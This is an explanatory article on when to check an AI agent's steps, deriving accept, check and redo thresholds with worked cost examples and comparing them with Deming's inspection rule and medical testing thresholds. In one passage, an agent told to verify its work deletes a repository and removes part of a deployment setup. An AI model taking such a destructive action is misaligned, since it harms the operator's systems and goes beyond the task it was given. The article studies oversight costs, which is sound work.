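# When to check an AI agent's steps: decision models of targeted, uniform and no checking

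## The choice and the quantities that decide it

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it take actions, such as editing a file, running a command or searching the web, and use the results to choose its next step. Most tasks worth giving to an agent take many steps, and any of them can go wrong. Whoever runs the agent has to decide how much of the work to check. Checking every step is slow and can cost more than the errors would have, but errors stay in the work if nothing is checked. Much of the theory comes from factory managers and computer engineers, who have studied the same choice since the 1940s for parts on a production line and for long computations on machines that can fail.

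A *step* is one action or intermediate result of an agent that can be right or wrong. A *check* is any procedure that passes or flags a step, such as a test or a review by a second model or a human. The operator, the person or company that runs the agent and bears the losses from its mistakes, can check all steps, some or none. *Uniform checking* means checking every step, or steps at fixed intervals or at random, regardless of their risk. *Targeted checking* means checking only steps that look riskier or likely to do more harm than the rest.

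The running example is an agent that takes 50 steps to change a piece of software, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. On average 2.5 of the 50 steps are wrong, and if errors are independent, the chance of a run with no wrong steps is 0.95 to the power 50, or about 8%. The operator does not know which steps are wrong. Fifty steps is a realistic length. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) ran two coding models on 500 tasks from real software projects, and the models averaged about 46 and 42 steps per task.

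### Six quantities

| Quantity | Letter | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | p | Probability, before any check, that a step is wrong | 0.05 |
| Error cost | L | Loss when a wrong step goes uncaught | 100 |
| Rework cost | R | Cost of redoing a flagged step, whether or not it was wrong | 10 |
| Checking cost | K | Cost of running one check | left open |
| True-positive rate | t | Share of wrong steps that the check flags | 1 if the check is perfect |
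| False-positive rate | f | Share of right steps that the check flags | 0 if the check is perfect |

The costs here are in dollars, but they could be in minutes or tokens (the chunks of text by which model providers bill), as long as they are all in the same unit. The 100 and the 10 are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and only the ratios between the costs affect the decision.

The error rate p depends on the model and the kind of step. A coding agent's wrong step might be a command that fails, or an edit that runs without an error but changes the wrong function. Five percent is close to at least one measurement on a current model. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra work through chains of 16 arithmetic steps on numbers of up to 16 digits, and estimated an error rate of 0.049 per step. At that rate, about 45% of chains should be correct,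 and 51 out of 100 were.

The error cost L is harder to estimate because it depends on what happens after the step. An uncaught mistake in a coding run may confuse someone for ten minutes, or it may break a release and take down a service. The size of a change is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake in it will do. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a production service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but the company's automated reviewer flagged it.

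L can also differ between steps that rest on the same information. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a customer's shipping address in memory. The address is sixty days old, and nothing contradicts it. The agent should use it without checking when posting routine printed documents, since a check would cost more than the occasional misdelivery. Before shipping something valuable, it should confirm the address. The address is equally likely to be out of date in both cases, but L is larger for the valuable shipment.

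The rework cost R covers everything a flag sets off, which for a coding agent means the tokens to redo the step and the minutes a person spends checking whether the flag is right. The operator incurs R for false alarms too. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the same reviewer, describes this as the "round trip" that a false positive causes for the developer. R is easy to underestimate because new edits can damage old work. In the coding tasks of *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 11.4% of requirements that had been working failed at a later check.

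For an automated check, the checking cost K is mostly tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that checking a step in the arithmetic chain with GPT-6 Astra took 0.874 times as many tokens as computing it, probably because the main way to check such a sum is to redo it. Code can be cheaper to check than to write. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired seven coding models with a separate critic model, whose output tokens cost $1.19 per million, against $5.37 for the most expensive coding model. But giving the critic the agent's full history as well as the changes raised its cost by 29–43%. At the top of the automated range, a review of one pull request (a proposed set of code changes) takes an average of $15–25 and 20 minutes, according to Anthropic. When the checker is a person, K is mostly that person's time.

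The true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f describe how good the check is, and an operator can usually trade one against the other. Anthropic's reviewer has an effort setting. At low settings it reports only the findings it is most confident in, which keeps false alarms down, and higher settings cover more. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a similar setting on OpenAI's code reviewer. They chose to catch fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that developers stop using a noisy tool. They want each finding to have a positive expected benefit, which is the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the human cost of verifying it, minus the chance that it is incorrect times the cost of a false alarm.

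That formula applies once a finding exists. An operator deciding whether to run the check at all needs t and f, and published figures often measure something else. Engineers at Anthropic marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, but that is a share of flags, whereas f is the share of right steps that get flagged. The figure also doesn't measure t, because the engineers couldn't mark bugs that the reviewer missed. When errors are rare, the share of flags that are false can be much larger than f. In the running example, a check that flags every wrong step and 5% of right ones raises 2.5 correct flags and about 2.4 false ones per run, so nearly half of its flags are false even though f is only 0.05.

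### What a check can be worth

Statistical decision theory provides a way to value a check. In *Applied statistical decision theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) worked out how to decide whether a sample is worth taking before taking it. The operator lists the results the sample could give, finds the best action after each one, and averages the losses from those actions, weighted by how likely each result is. The operator then compares this average with the expected loss from the best action available without the sample. Ronald Howard developed the idea further in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*.

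The *value of information* from checking an agent's step is how much the check lowers expected cost by changing what the operator or the agent does next, before subtracting the cost of the check, K. The check is worth running if this value exceeds K.

The easiest case is a perfect check, with t = 1 and f = 0. Suppose the operator can either accept a step or have the agent redo it, and that redoing it always produces a correct one.

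| | Step is right (95%) | Step is wrong (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept without checking | 0 | L = 100 | pL = 5 |
| Redo without checking | R = 10 | R = 10 | R = 10 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 0 (accept) | R = 10 (redo) | pR = 0.5 |

Without information, the operator's lowest expected cost is the smaller of the first two rows, min(pL, R) = 5, which here means accepting the step. With perfect information, the operator redoes the step only when it is wrong, at an expected cost of 0.5. The difference, 4.5, is the *expected value of perfect information*. No check of this step can be worth more than that, and a real check is worth less because it misses some errors and raises some false alarms.

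If costs add up across steps, the ceiling for the whole run is 50 × 4.5 = 225. A $15–25 code review costs more than the 4.5 ceiling for a single step, but it covers the product of many steps at once, so 225 is the fairer comparison.

The ceiling, which is the value of perfect information, rises with p until p reaches R/L, which is 0.1 here, and then falls. Below 0.1, accepting the step is the better action without a check, and perfect information is worth p(L − R), or 90p. Above 0.1, redoing the step is better, and perfect information is worth R(1 − p). Its value is therefore 0.9 at an error rate of 1%, 9 at 10% and 5 at 50%. A step that is almost certainly wrong is a poor candidate for checking because the operator already knows to redo it.

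### Information that changes nothing

All of this value comes from the third row of the table, where the action depends on the check's result. If the operator would accept the step whatever the result, even a perfect check has no value. The check passes the step in 95% of cases, which lowers the expected loss to 0, and flags it in the other 5%, which raises the expected loss to 100. The average is still 5, and the operator has also spent K on the check.

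Wang and colleagues prove this in general: for a fixed action, the expected loss averaged over all possible results of a check equals the expected loss before the check. So a system that scores checks by how much they reduce the expected loss of the action already proposed will never rate a check as worth running. Their own system lets the agent decline to act, and scores a check by how much it improves the choice between acting and declining. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) uses the same principle to decide when an agent should consult a critic, though the critic's advice may itself be wrong.

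Agents fail in this way quite often. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the critic correctly confirmed that the agent's code did not clean up properly after a cancelled task, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the agent had finished a repair. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, evidence against the error was already in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. The sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out cases where a flag helped prevent failure, and a language model did the annotating.

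Results are better when a person receives the flags. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change the code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The other comments may have taught someone something, but they had no value for that piece of code.

In the textbook theory, the value of information is never negative, because a decision maker can always ignore what they learn. This guarantee is weaker for agents for two reasons. First, many systems act on every flag automatically, so a bad enough check can leave the operator worse off than no check, even if K is zero. Second, the theory assumes that checking doesn't change the work, but an agent's checks can. In another run from *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, an agent told to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for one more test, which removed part of the deployment setup, and it failed a task that it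 had passed without the instructions.

### The simplest assumptions

The run's total of 225 is one step's value multiplied by 50. This calculation relies on four assumptions, and real runs violate each of them to some extent.

- Steps are independent, so an error at one step says nothing about the next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models kept going correctly for longer when they could see less of their own history, because earlier mistakes in view lead to new ones.
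- Steps are alike, with the same p, L and R, and a check works equally well on all of them. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of wrong answers varied sharply from point to point along their chains, even though every step was the same type of sum.
- Costs add up, so two uncaught errors cost 2L and a wrong step does no harm to the steps after it. When Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, traced 1,184 failed coding runs, the median run made its decisive error by step 7 and showed no outward sign of it until about step 16, with the agent building on the mistake in between.
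- Rework always succeeds, so R buys a right step. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), three Claude models that received an external checker's findings about rule violations in their code managed a repair in 69%, 90% and 93% of runs.

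## Deciding whether to check a single step

With an imperfect check, the operator can accept the step, have the agent redo it without checking, or run the check and redo the step only if the check flags it. Accepting costs pL on average and redoing costs R, as before. The expected cost of checking has four parts. The table gives the value of each for the running example (p = 0.05, L = 100, R = 10) with a check that costs K = 1, catches 80% of wrong steps (t = 0.8) and flags 10% of right ones (f = 0.1).

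| Part of the cost of checking | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Running the check | K | 1.00 |
| Redoing a wrong step that the check flags | ptR | 0.40 |
| Missing a wrong step | p(1 − t)L | 1.00 |
| Redoing a right step that the check flags | (1 − p)fR | 0.95 |
| Total | | 3.35 |

Accepting the step would cost 5 and redoing it would cost 10. Checking is the best of the three options and saves 1.65 compared with accepting. Before subtracting K, the check is worth 2.65 and a perfect check would be worth 4.5. Missed errors account for 0.90 of the difference and false alarms for the other 0.95.

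### The two thresholds

With the costs and the quality of the check fixed, the best action depends only on the error rate. Checking beats accepting when:

- K + ptR + p(1 − t)L + (1 − p)fR < pL
- K + ptR + pL − ptL + fR − pfR < pL (multiplying out)
- K + fR < ptL − ptR + pfR (cancelling pL and moving the other terms in p to the right)
- p > (K + fR) / (t(L − R) + fR)

The right-hand side of the last line is the *break-even error rate*, at which checking and accepting cost the same on average. In the example it is 2/73, or about 2.7%. Checking costs K + fR = 2 more than accepting when the step is right and t(L − R) − K = 71 less when it is wrong, so it is worthwhile once wrong steps are common enough for the total savings to outweigh the total losses.

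Checking beats redoing when:

- K + ptR + p(1 − t)L + (1 − p)fR < R
- K + pR + p(1 − t)(L − R) + fR − pfR < R (writing ptR as pR − p(1 − t)R)
- p((1 − t)(L − R) + (1 − f)R) < (1 − f)R − K (collecting the terms in p on the left)
- p < ((1 − f)R − K) / ((1 − t)(L − R) + (1 − f)R)

This upper limit, the redo threshold, is 8/27 in the example, or about 29.6%. The operator should accept steps with an error rate below 2.7%, check those between 2.7% and 29.6%, and redo those above 29.6% without checking them.

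### When no error rate justifies a check

The next table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time. Its last column gives the checking cost above which no error rate would justify a check.

| Change from the example | Break-even error rate | Redo threshold | Best action at p = 5% | Highest K worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 29.6% | Check | 6.30 |
| K = 3 | 5.5% | 22.2% | Accept | 6.30 |
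| L = 20 | 22.2% | 72.7% | Accept | 3.50 |
| L = 1,000 | 0.25% | 3.9% | Redo | 6.93 |
| R = 2 | 1.5% | 3.7% | Redo | 1.37 |
| R = 30 | 6.8% | 63.4% | Accept | 14.70 |
| t = 0.5 | 4.3% | 14.8% | Check | 3.60 |
| t = 0.95 | 2.3% | 59.3% | Check | 7.65 |
| f = 0 | 1.4% | 32.1% | Check | 7.20 |
| f = 0.3 | 5.3% | 24.0% | Accept | 4.50 |

As K rises, the two thresholds move closer together until they meet at p = R/L, where accepting the step and redoing it have the same expected cost. The value of the check peaks at that point, as does the value of perfect information. Before subtracting K, the check's peak value is R(1 − R/L)(t − f), or 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 in the example. If K is higher than this, the operator should never run the check, whatever the value of p.

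The formula depends on the check's quality only through t − f. In the example with K = 1, a check can be worthwhile only if t − f is above 1/9, or about 0.11. A check that flags 10% of right steps must therefore catch more than 21% of wrong ones. Some checks fall below this threshold. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked coding models whether finished implementations were correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. If half of the implementations were wrong, t − f was 0.06. Such a check is worth at most 0.54 in the example, which is less than K at every error rate.

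Checking a step is also never worthwhile if redoing it takes less than about 1.45 times the resources needed to check it.

### Rare errors and costly errors

When errors are rare, false alarms cost more than catching errors saves, because nearly every step is correct and any correct step can trigger a false alarm. At an error rate of 1%, the example check saves 0.72 per step by catching errors but loses 0.99 to needless rework, so the operator would lose money even if the check were free.

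Redoing a flagged step is worthwhile only if the probability that the step is wrong exceeds R/L, which is 10% here. About 30% of flags are correct when the error rate is 5%, but only 7.5% are correct when it is 1%. At the lower rate, the operator should ignore the flags, so the check has no value. The share of correct flags reaches 10% at an error rate of 1.4%, which is the break-even rate for a free check.

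Benchmarks can hide the problem because they usually contain many errors. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models spot fabricated citations, using a set in which more than half of the entries were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 15.4% of valid entries, so about 87% of its flags were correct. If only 2% of entries were fabricated and these two rates stayed the same, about one flag in nine would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 5.0% of valid entries, so about one in six of its flags would be correct at the same 2% fabrication rate. At the example's costs, and before subtracting K, the Gemini check is more valuable than the Claude check when fewer than about 2.6% of entries are fabricated.

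A high error cost, by contrast, favors a stricter check. Making the check stricter raises both t and f. This is worthwhile if the gain from catching more errors, p(L − R) times the increase in t, exceeds the loss from more false alarms, (1 − p)R times the increase in f. In the example, each additional percentage point of false positives must come with at least 2.1 additional points of true positives. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, 0.19 points are enough.

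Kim and colleagues also measured such a tradeoff when they let GPT-5.1 look up citations in databases. Its true-positive rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false-positive rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. At an error rate of 5% and the example's costs, the extra catches gain 0.59 per entry and the extra false alarms lose 0.64, so the lookups are a slight loss even if they are free. With L = 200, the extra catches gain 1.24, and the lookups are worthwhile if they cost less than about 0.60 per entry.

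Checking isn't always the best action when errors are costly, though. At p = 5% and L = 1,000, the example check lets 1% of steps through wrong. Those errors alone have an expected cost of 10 per step, as much as redoing the step, so the operator should redo every step without checking. Raising t to 0.98 lifts the redo threshold from 3.9% to 27.8% and makes checking the best action again.

At an error rate of 5%, the example operator should accept steps with an error cost below about 59, check those between 59 and 765, and redo the rest. Wang and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for agents acting on stored memories, except that the agent declines to act instead of redoing the step. If the check is imperfect, declining without a check is always best once the error cost is high enough. Checking can remain best at any higher error cost if the check is perfect and K is below (1 −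 p) times the cost of declining.

They also tested their system on 500 cases at each of three loss levels, keeping the memory and the action the same. It ran a check in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. A version that ignored the loss checked 15.8% of cases at every level. In the high-loss group, that version went ahead with a harmful action 64.2% of the time, while the full system never did.

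### The same thresholds in medicine

Doctors have used this model for decades. When a patient may have a disease, the doctor can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing. Pauker and Kassirer derived the two limits in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), calling the lower one the "testing" threshold and the upper one the "test-treatment" threshold.

| Medicine | An agent's step |
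|---|---|
| The patient has the disease | The step is wrong |
| Withhold treatment, test, treat | Accept, check, redo |
| Loss from treating a healthy patient (l) | R |
| Benefit of treating a sick patient (b) | L − R |
| Cost and harm of the test | K |
| Sensitivity | t |
| 1 − specificity | f |

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, write the testing threshold as [(1 − specificity) × l + cost of the test] / [(1 − specificity) × l + sensitivity × b]. Substituting from the table gives the break-even error rate, (K + fR) / (fR + t(L − R)). The same substitution turns their test-treatment threshold into the redo threshold. They find that a test is most valuable when treating and not treating are equally good. They trace part of the formula to 1884, when Charles Sanders Peirce valued tornado forecasts by the profit from correct predictions minus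 the loss from false ones.

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, describes a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. An untreated clot kills 10% of patients and a treated one 2%, so treatment reduces the risk for a sick patient by 8 percentage points. The drugs kill 1% of patients who have no clot. A scan shows with certainty whether there is a clot but carries a 0.2% risk of death. When losses are measured as risk of death, with t = 1 and f = 0, the same formulas give a testing threshold of 0.2/8 = 2.5% and a test-treatment threshold of (1 − 0.2)/1 = 80%.

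Medical experience also suggests that people set these thresholds badly by intuition. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when doctors start treatment for tuberculosis. Most doctors said they would want the probability of disease to be at least 20–50%, but calculations from the harms and benefits put the threshold at around 2–3%. Doctors may set it higher because they mind a death caused by unnecessary treatment more than a death from untreated disease. An operator who dislikes false alarms could similarly accept steps that deserve a check.

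Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds treat t and f as fixed, whereas the best cut-off for a graded test depends on how likely the disease is. Using one cut-off everywhere makes the testing region too narrow. This matters for verifier models, many of which output a score. When errors are rare, an operator may reject a check because it raises too many false alarms, even though a higher cut-off would have made it worth running.

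The same structure holds for language models. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) consider a system that uses a cheap score to decide whether to accept a model's output, reject it or send it for an expensive check. They prove that if the score is an accurate probability that the output is correct, some best policy has two thresholds and uses the expensive check only for scores between them. They assume that the expensive check is never wrong. In the running example, a perfect check costing 1 would be worth running at error rates from 1.1% to 90%.

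### When rework spoils a right step

So far a false alarm has only wasted effort. But an agent told that its correct work is wrong may "fix" it and introduce an error, just as Habbema's drugs can kill a patient who never had a clot. Let h be the probability that rework turns a right step wrong. A false alarm then costs R + hL instead of R, and so does redoing a right step without a check. The thresholds become:

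- break-even error rate: (K + f(R + hL)) / (t(L − R) + f(R + hL))
- redo threshold: ((1 − f)(R + hL) − K) / ((1 − t)(L − R) + (1 − f)(R + hL))

| Right steps that rework spoils (h) | Cost of a false alarm | Break-even error rate | Redo threshold | Net value of the check at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.7% | 29.6% | 1.65 |
| 5% | 15 | 3.4% | 39.7% | 1.18 |
| 10% | 20 | 4.1% | 47.2% | 0.70 |
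| 20% | 30 | 5.3% | 57.8% | −0.25 |

The objection is therefore serious for steps with low error rates. At p = 5%, the check stops being worthwhile once h exceeds about 17%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that models reconsidering their answers without new evidence changed between 1.4% and 19.1% of right answers to wrong ones in six model–task pairs, a range that includes this threshold.

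An agent that can question a flag may do less damage. *CP-Agent* (2026) describes 19 cases in which noisy tests rejected a correct program written by a competitive-programming agent. None of these false alarms caused the agent to fail. In one case, the agent looked for a genuine counterexample, found none and kept its solution. With so few cases, the true spoilage rate could still be as high as about 15%.

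Spoilage also raises the redo threshold, because redoing without a check puts every right step at risk. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows how severe this is when most work is already right. If 95% of answers are correct, a revision step that spoils more than 1 in 19 of the correct ones lowers accuracy, even if it repairs every wrong answer. A check with f = 0.1 limits the risk because the agent redoes only a tenth of its right steps. The number of wrong steps then falls as long as h is below about 42%, assuming rework repairs every wrong step the check flags.

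Rework can also fail to fix a wrong step. If it repairs only a share c of wrong steps, the saving from catching an error falls from L − R to cL − R. If K and R are set to zero, so that only wrong results count, the break-even error rate simplifies to fh / (tc + fh). *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of the same form, in which interrupting an agent helps only if its failure rate exceeds d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that the interruptions rescue and d is the share of successful runs that they ruin. In the same paper, a critic that predicted failure accurately still cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points.

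In the simplest case, the agent retries the step from scratch with the same chance of error, so h = p and c = 1 − p. Redoing the step without a check costs R + pL, which is always more than accepting it, so this only makes sense if a stronger model or a person does the rework. With the example's other values, checking still beats accepting at error rates between about 3.3% and 87%, and its net value at 5% is 0.98.

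## Identical, independent steps: check all or none

Checking only some of the steps in a run, such as every second or every tenth, never beats the better of checking all and checking none if the steps are identical and independent and the run's total cost is the sum of the costs of its steps.

### Why a fraction never wins

Suppose the operator checks a fraction x of the steps, at random or at fixed intervals. Weighting the costs of a checked and an unchecked step by their shares gives the average cost per step:

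- x(K + ptR + p(1 − t)L + (1 − p)fR) + (1 − x)pL
- = pL − x(pt(L − R) − K − (1 − p)fR)

The last bracket is the net saving from one check, and it does not contain x. The cost is therefore a straight line in x, so its lowest point is at one end. The operator should check every step if the saving is positive and none if it is negative. If the saving is zero, the cost is the same whatever fraction is checked.

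The table gives the cost per step for the example check at four error rates.

| Error rate | Check none | Check a random half | Check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.635 | 2.27 |
| 2.74% (break-even) | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 4.175 | 3.35 |
| 9% | 9.00 | 6.715 | 4.43 |

Over the 50-step run at p = 5%, checking none costs 250, checking half costs 208.75 and checking all costs 167.50. Per step, that is 5 without checking and 3.35 with checking, while redoing a step without checking it costs 10. Any mixture of the three actions costs a weighted average of these amounts, so it can't cost less per step than checking every step.

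If a reviewer has time for only 20 checks in the run, the operator should still use all 20. These checks save 20 × 1.65 = 33, whichever steps the reviewer looks at.

Letting early results decide how much to check later doesn't help either. The operator already knows p and the steps are independent, so flags among the first steps carry no information about the rest. For example, a plan might check ten steps and go on to the other 40 only if the check flags at least one of the ten. The check flags 13.5% of all steps, counting both correct and incorrect ones, so the plan continues in about 77% of runs and checks 40.6 steps on average. Its expected cost is about 183, the same as for checking 40.6 steps chosen at random, and more than the 167.50 for checking all 50. Alexander Mood proved the corresponding result for factory lots in 1943.

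An operator who is uncertain about p but wants to minimize expected cost still does best by checking all steps or none, because the cost is linear in p. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the expected cost per step is 5.00 with no checking and 3.35 with full checking, the same as if p were known to be 5%. Checking only some steps makes sense for an operator who wants to limit worst-case regret (the extra cost compared with the better policy) instead of minimizing expected cost. Checking about 78% of steps limits this regret to 0.99 per step, whichever rate is the true one, compared with up to 1.27 for checking all steps and 4.57 for checking none.

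### Deming's rule for incoming parts

The best-known version of this result comes from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he considered a factory that buys parts, some of them defective, and builds them into a product. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) states the rule using three costs: k1 for inspecting one part, k2 for repairing the product if a defective part gets into it, and k for finding a replacement part. k2 includes taking the product apart, reassembling it and retesting it.

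Inspecting every part costs k1 + pk per part, and inspecting none costs p(k2 + k). The factory has to replace a defective part in either case, so pk cancels and the choice depends on whether k1 or pk2 is larger. The factory should inspect every part if p is above k1/k2 and none if p is below it.

One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Repairing a bad circuit once it was in a set cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, so testing lost the company about $0.296 per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 of them. In another example, a department store should have checked every transaction, even though 999 in 1,000 were correct. Checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even error rate was 0.05%, half the actual rate of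 0.1%.

SPC for Excel also describes a card game for teaching the rule. Players deal 15 cards and treat clubs as defective, so p is 25%. With k1 = $1 and k2 = $10, inspecting every card costs about $20 on average and inspecting none costs about $42. With k1 = $2 and k2 = $5, inspecting every card costs about $40 on average and inspecting none costs about $29. Inspecting every second card would cost about $31 in the first case and $34 in the second, more than the better option in each.

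Deming's costs translate into those of an agent's step as follows.

| Incoming part | Agent's step |
|---|---|
| Cost of inspecting one part (k1) | K |
| Cost of a replacement part (k) | R |
| Full cost of letting a defective part through (k2 + k) | L |
| Repair cost without the replacement part (k2) | L − R |
| Inspection that is always right | t = 1, f = 0 |

With these substitutions, k1/k2 becomes K/(L − R), the break-even error rate for a perfect check, which is about 1.1% in the running example. The example check is imperfect and breaks even only at 2.7%, so an operator who used Deming's ratio would check too often. At p = 2%, a perfect check would save 0.80 per step, but the example check loses 0.54 per step because it misses some errors and raises false alarms.

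Deming's rule has no equivalent of the redo threshold, because replacing an uninspected part with another from the same supply doesn't make a defect less likely. Retrying a step from scratch likewise doesn't help an agent if the chance of error stays the same.

### What the rule assumes

SPC for Excel lists four assumptions: the analysis covers only one kind of part, the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, the product fails that test if and only if the part is defective, and there is a supply of parts to replace the defective ones.

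The final test matters most for an agent. It ensures that the factory eventually finds every defective part, so k2 is the cost of repair. Similarly, if a coding agent's work goes through a thorough test suite, L is mostly the cost of tracing and fixing the error. Without such a test, L also includes any harm the error does in use, which is harder to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, sees the same problem in factories. He calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but says that the cost of accepting a defective part is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which nobody can easily measure.

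If redoing every step isn't a serious option, an operator only needs to know whether L, the loss from an uncaught error, is above or below the limit for accepting a step. In the example that limit is about 59, so an operator who is sure that L is at least 80 doesn't need to know whether it is 100 or 150. Not knowing L precisely is a problem when its plausible values lie on both sides of the limit.

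The supplier's process must also be in *statistical control*, which means that its output varies only as much as chance would produce in a stable process. Factories judge this with a control chart, which plots successive batches against limits that chance alone would rarely cross. Long before, in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), a speech in New Delhi, Deming had argued that a process has a measurable capability only when it is in control. He showed a chart of defect rates for 20 workers doing essentially the same job, and all the rates fell within the control limits around 2%. That 2% was a property of the system they worked in, and it would continue until management changed something.

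Without statistical control, the average of past batches is a poor forecast of the next one, and there is no single p to compare with k1/k2. An agent's error rate is most likely to be stable while the model, instructions, tools and mix of tasks stay the same. Suppose p is 5% and the operator learns how many steps were actually wrong in each batch of 200. The usual limits of three standard deviations for a batch's error rate are then about 0.4% and 9.6%, so a batch with 20 wrong steps (10%) would suggest that something has changed.

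### When the error rate is unknown or unstable

Even when no inspection is the best choice under the rule, the factory should still inspect some parts. SPC for Excel advises inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is still in control. These inspections lose money on the parts themselves, but they check whether the estimate of p still holds.

Occasional checks to detect a rise in the error rate p can lose little. In the running example, each check loses 1.27 when p = 1%, so checking one step in 20 loses about 64 per 1,000 steps. If p then rises to 9%, each unchecked step loses 4.57 more than a checked one, so noticing the rise 14 steps sooner makes up for the 64. But at p = 9%, a check catches an error in 7.2% of the steps it examines, so with one check every 20 steps, the first catch comes after about 280 steps on average.

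In the 1971 speech, Deming still recommended sampling each incoming lot and accepting or rejecting it by formal rules that would guarantee a desired level of quality in the accepted lots. He also wanted buyers to use the supplier's control chart to decide what help to give. If the chart shows a lack of control, there are erratic conditions that the supplier can clean up. If it shows control but too many defects, the supplier has to change the process itself.

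By 1986 Deming had turned against sampling. According to Baudin, he called it a waste of money in *Out of the Crisis* and said it guaranteed that some customers would receive defective products. Today's factories, as Baudin describes them, come closer to all-or-none inspection. They accept shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspect every unit from new or untrusted ones until the situation improves. An operator could treat a new model or an unfamiliar type of task like a new supplier and check every step at first.

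Baudin gives an example of how little sampling achieves when a supplier is both good and stable. A factory receives 1,000 units a day and has found three defects in the last million. If it inspects nothing, a day's lot has about a 0.4% chance of containing a defect. Inspecting 260 units lowers the chance of passing a defect to production to 0.3%, 510 units to 0.2% and 760 units to 0.1%. The risk again falls in proportion to the number of units inspected, so inspecting about a quarter of the lot removes about a quarter of the risk.

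But a single defect in the sample would be strong evidence that the supplier's process had changed. Baudin would then inspect every unit until he was confident that quality had recovered. He still recommends inspecting all or none on any given day, and switching between the two based on evidence about the process.

### The dispute over the rule

Deming had written about the subject in an earlier book, published in 1982, and statisticians soon criticized his views. Barlow and Zhang published *A Critique of Deming's Discussion of Acceptance Sampling Procedures* in 1984, and Vardeman argued that inspection still had a role in *The Legitimate Role of Inspection in Modern SQC* (statistical quality control) in 1986.

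The arithmetic is hard to fault. The rule's weakness is that it takes p as given. A factory that knows p, and knows that it is constant, would learn little from a sample, but factories often take samples because they don't know p. If the defect rate is stable, the factory should inspect nothing when the rate is well below break-even and everything when it is well above. If the rate varies from lot to lot and crosses break-even, a sample can pay for itself by showing which lots to inspect in full.

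Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, tested the rule against factory experience in 1985. He agreed that the rule depends on continuous monitoring with control charts, and added that batches made while the process is out of control must not reach the inspection station. In the cases he analyzed, practice followed the rule, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Because the cases were selected, they show that the rule can work in a factory, but not how often its assumptions hold.

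His findings gave less support to Deming's larger aim of improving processes until full inspection could stop. In several of the cases, full inspection had not stopped after a long time, and Papadakis concluded that it would remain necessary indefinitely. This is consistent with the rule, under which inspection continues as long as p stays above the break-even rate.

Deming would probably have recommended working on the process in such cases. In 1971 he warned that a calculation of this kind gives the best policy only under the conditions it assumes, and that "we may be smart to use some dynamite and alter the conditions." In one case, calculations had put the best workload for an inspector at 60 items a day, which would have required more inspectors than the company could find or house. Better supervision and changes to the physical conditions tripled that workload.

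In the running example, full checking lowers the cost per step from 5.00 to 3.35. Reducing the agent's error rate from 5% to 2% would lower it to 2.00 without any checks. That improvement would therefore save 1.35 more per step than the best checking policy, or 67.50 more per run, before subtracting its own cost.

### The general theorem and its limits

In 1994, Vander Wiel and Vardeman showed that the all-or-none result holds far beyond Deming's setting. They proved that an optimal policy inspects every item or none if two conditions hold. First, the characteristics of the items must be independent and identically distributed, meaning that each item is a separate draw from the same probabilities. Second, the total cost of inspection must be a sum of costs that are determined item by item and in the same way for each.

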